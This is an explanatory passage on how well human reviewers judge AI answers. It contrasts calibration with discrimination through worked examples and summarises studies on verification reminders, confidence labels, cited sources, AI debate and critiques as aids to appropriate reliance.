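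Both errors involve expecting too much or too little of a model overall. Failing to tell good output from bad is a separate problem and, as the four judges of one model showed, harder to correct. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. A pessimistic reviewer gives 800 of the answers a 60% chance of being right, and 776 of them are. The reviewer gives the other 200 a 40% chance, and 124 of them are right. Under a rule that accepts only answers rated at least 80% likely to be right, this reviewer would reject all 1,000.

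The reviewer's employer can correct for this without changing how the reviewer rates answers. From records of past answers, the employer could learn that answers this reviewer rates at 60% are right about 97% of the time, and that those rated at 40% are right 62% of the time. The employer can then lower the threshold for this reviewer from 80% to 60%. This works because the reviewer gives higher ratings to answers that are more likely to be right. As long as that holds, the employer can set a threshold on the reviewer's scale that matches whatever true probability it wants to require.

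Now take a reviewer who has no discrimination but is perfectly calibrated, and says "90%" about every answer. No threshold can separate the good answers from the bad. If the employer insists on rejecting 200 answers anyway, the reviewer has to pick them at random:

| Who picks the 200 answers to reject | Errors stopped | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic reviewer | 76 | 124 |
| Reviewer without discrimination | about 20 | about 180 |

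More generally, let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *G* the gain from accepting a right answer, and *L* the loss from accepting a wrong one. A reviewer without discrimination who accepts a share *q* of the right answers also accepts a share *q* of the wrong ones. The average value of the reviewer's decisions, per answer, is

value = q × [aG − (1 − a)L]

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the reviewer. The best *q* is 1 if that part is positive and 0 if it is negative. The employer should therefore accept everything or reject everything, and the reviewer only adds cost.

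Suppose a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Accepting all 1,000 answers would give 900 − 2,000, a net loss of 1,100, so the employer should not use the model without a reviewer who can tell right answers from wrong ones. With the pessimist and a corrected threshold, the employer accepts 776 right answers and 24 wrong ones, for a net gain of 776 − 480 = 296.

The correction works only if the employer eventually finds out which answers were right and asks reviewers for their confidence rather than a yes or no. A reviewer whose pessimism varies over time or by topic needs more than one threshold. A new version of the model may also make the old records misleading.

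### Warnings, confidence scores and sources

The same distinction helps in judging remedies, since a measure that makes people accept fewer wrong answers may just make them accept fewer answers overall. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this with 400 online workers. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers arranged for half of the advice on the logic questions to be wrong.

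One group saw the plain advice. Another saw it with a line reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words to which the model had given a low probability. The last group got an argument or calculation that stopped short of stating the answer. These are the results for logic questions on which the participant and the advice differed at first:

| Form of advice | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | AUC |
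|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.55 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.64 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.57 |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 37% | 0.61 |

In the AUC figures, following the advice counts as high confidence in it. All three changes reduced over-reliance, but only the reminder clearly improved the balance between helpful and unhelpful reliance. That result may be a fluke, because the researchers ran several comparisons without correcting for this, and the reminder made no clear difference to the balance on the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people who see the same reminder every day may learn to ignore it.

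The jar task shows how a measure can make people more reluctant to follow advice without making them more discerning. When the advice left out the final number, the share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.55. People also spent much longer on this version.

A system could instead show a confidence level with each answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 adults solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The advice came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with a fitting label, but by only 2 points when the label was misleading.

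The fitting labels, which the researchers call "calibrated", showed high confidence for every right answer and low confidence for every wrong one. No real system can do this, and one that is calibrated in the usual sense will still sometimes be confident and wrong. The two kinds of label also came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles may explain some of the gap. The experiment does show that people respond strongly to a confidence label, whether or not it is accurate.

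Misleading confidence labels seem to have led people to reject right advice more often than to accept wrong advice. Among people who were wrong at first and saw right advice labeled as low confidence, far more ended up wrong than right. Most people who were right at first kept their answer when they saw wrong advice labeled as high confidence. An AI system that understates its confidence could therefore leave many users with wrong answers, even though cautious wording seems responsible.

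Sources are a more promising remedy, because they let people check an answer without knowing the subject. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw a model's answer with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

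| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources helped people tell the two apart, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

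But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. On questions where the model was wrong and gave sources, people who opened one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who opened sources chose to do so and may already have been more careful, yet most of them were still wrong. They also spent about twice as long on each question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. An overseer who checked sources at that pace would get through about 28 cases an hour instead of 56, so an employer who set a target of 50 would leave little time for checking.

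The sources in this study were mostly accurate and relevant, and the questions were simple enough for readers to find the answers in those sources. Even the dermatology physicians often misread the passages they were shown. Sources probably help most when recognising the answer takes less skill than working it out.

### Can argument replace expertise?

If experts are scarce or models outperform them, another option is to help non-experts judge. In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to attack than to defend, so that the judge can follow the argument without being able to solve the problem.

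In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested whether debates between AI models help people judge answers correctly. Human judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while the models could read and quote them. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. A later experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used topics people already had strong opinions about. On claims about COVID-19, people judged about 10 percentage points more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after hearing one. People who already held mainstream views gained more than sceptics did.

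The 2026 results from Palod and colleagues are less impressive, since arguments for and against an answer were no more helpful than a reasoning trace when people judged science and mathematics problems. The results may differ because some arguments are easier to check than others. Most readers can tell whether a quotation from a story supports a claim about the plot, but a disputed step in a physics problem may be as hard to judge as the original answer.

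A simpler form of help is a critique, in which a model only points out possible faults. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that people who read a model's critiques found flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. But a model that criticized everything would also help people catch more errors. To show that critiques improve judgement, a study also has to count the good answers that people reject after reading one.

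Debate also usually relies on one of the two answers being right, which an overseer at work can't be sure of. If two models recommend different wrong doses and argue only about which to use, a judge who follows the debate perfectly will still approve a wrong dose.
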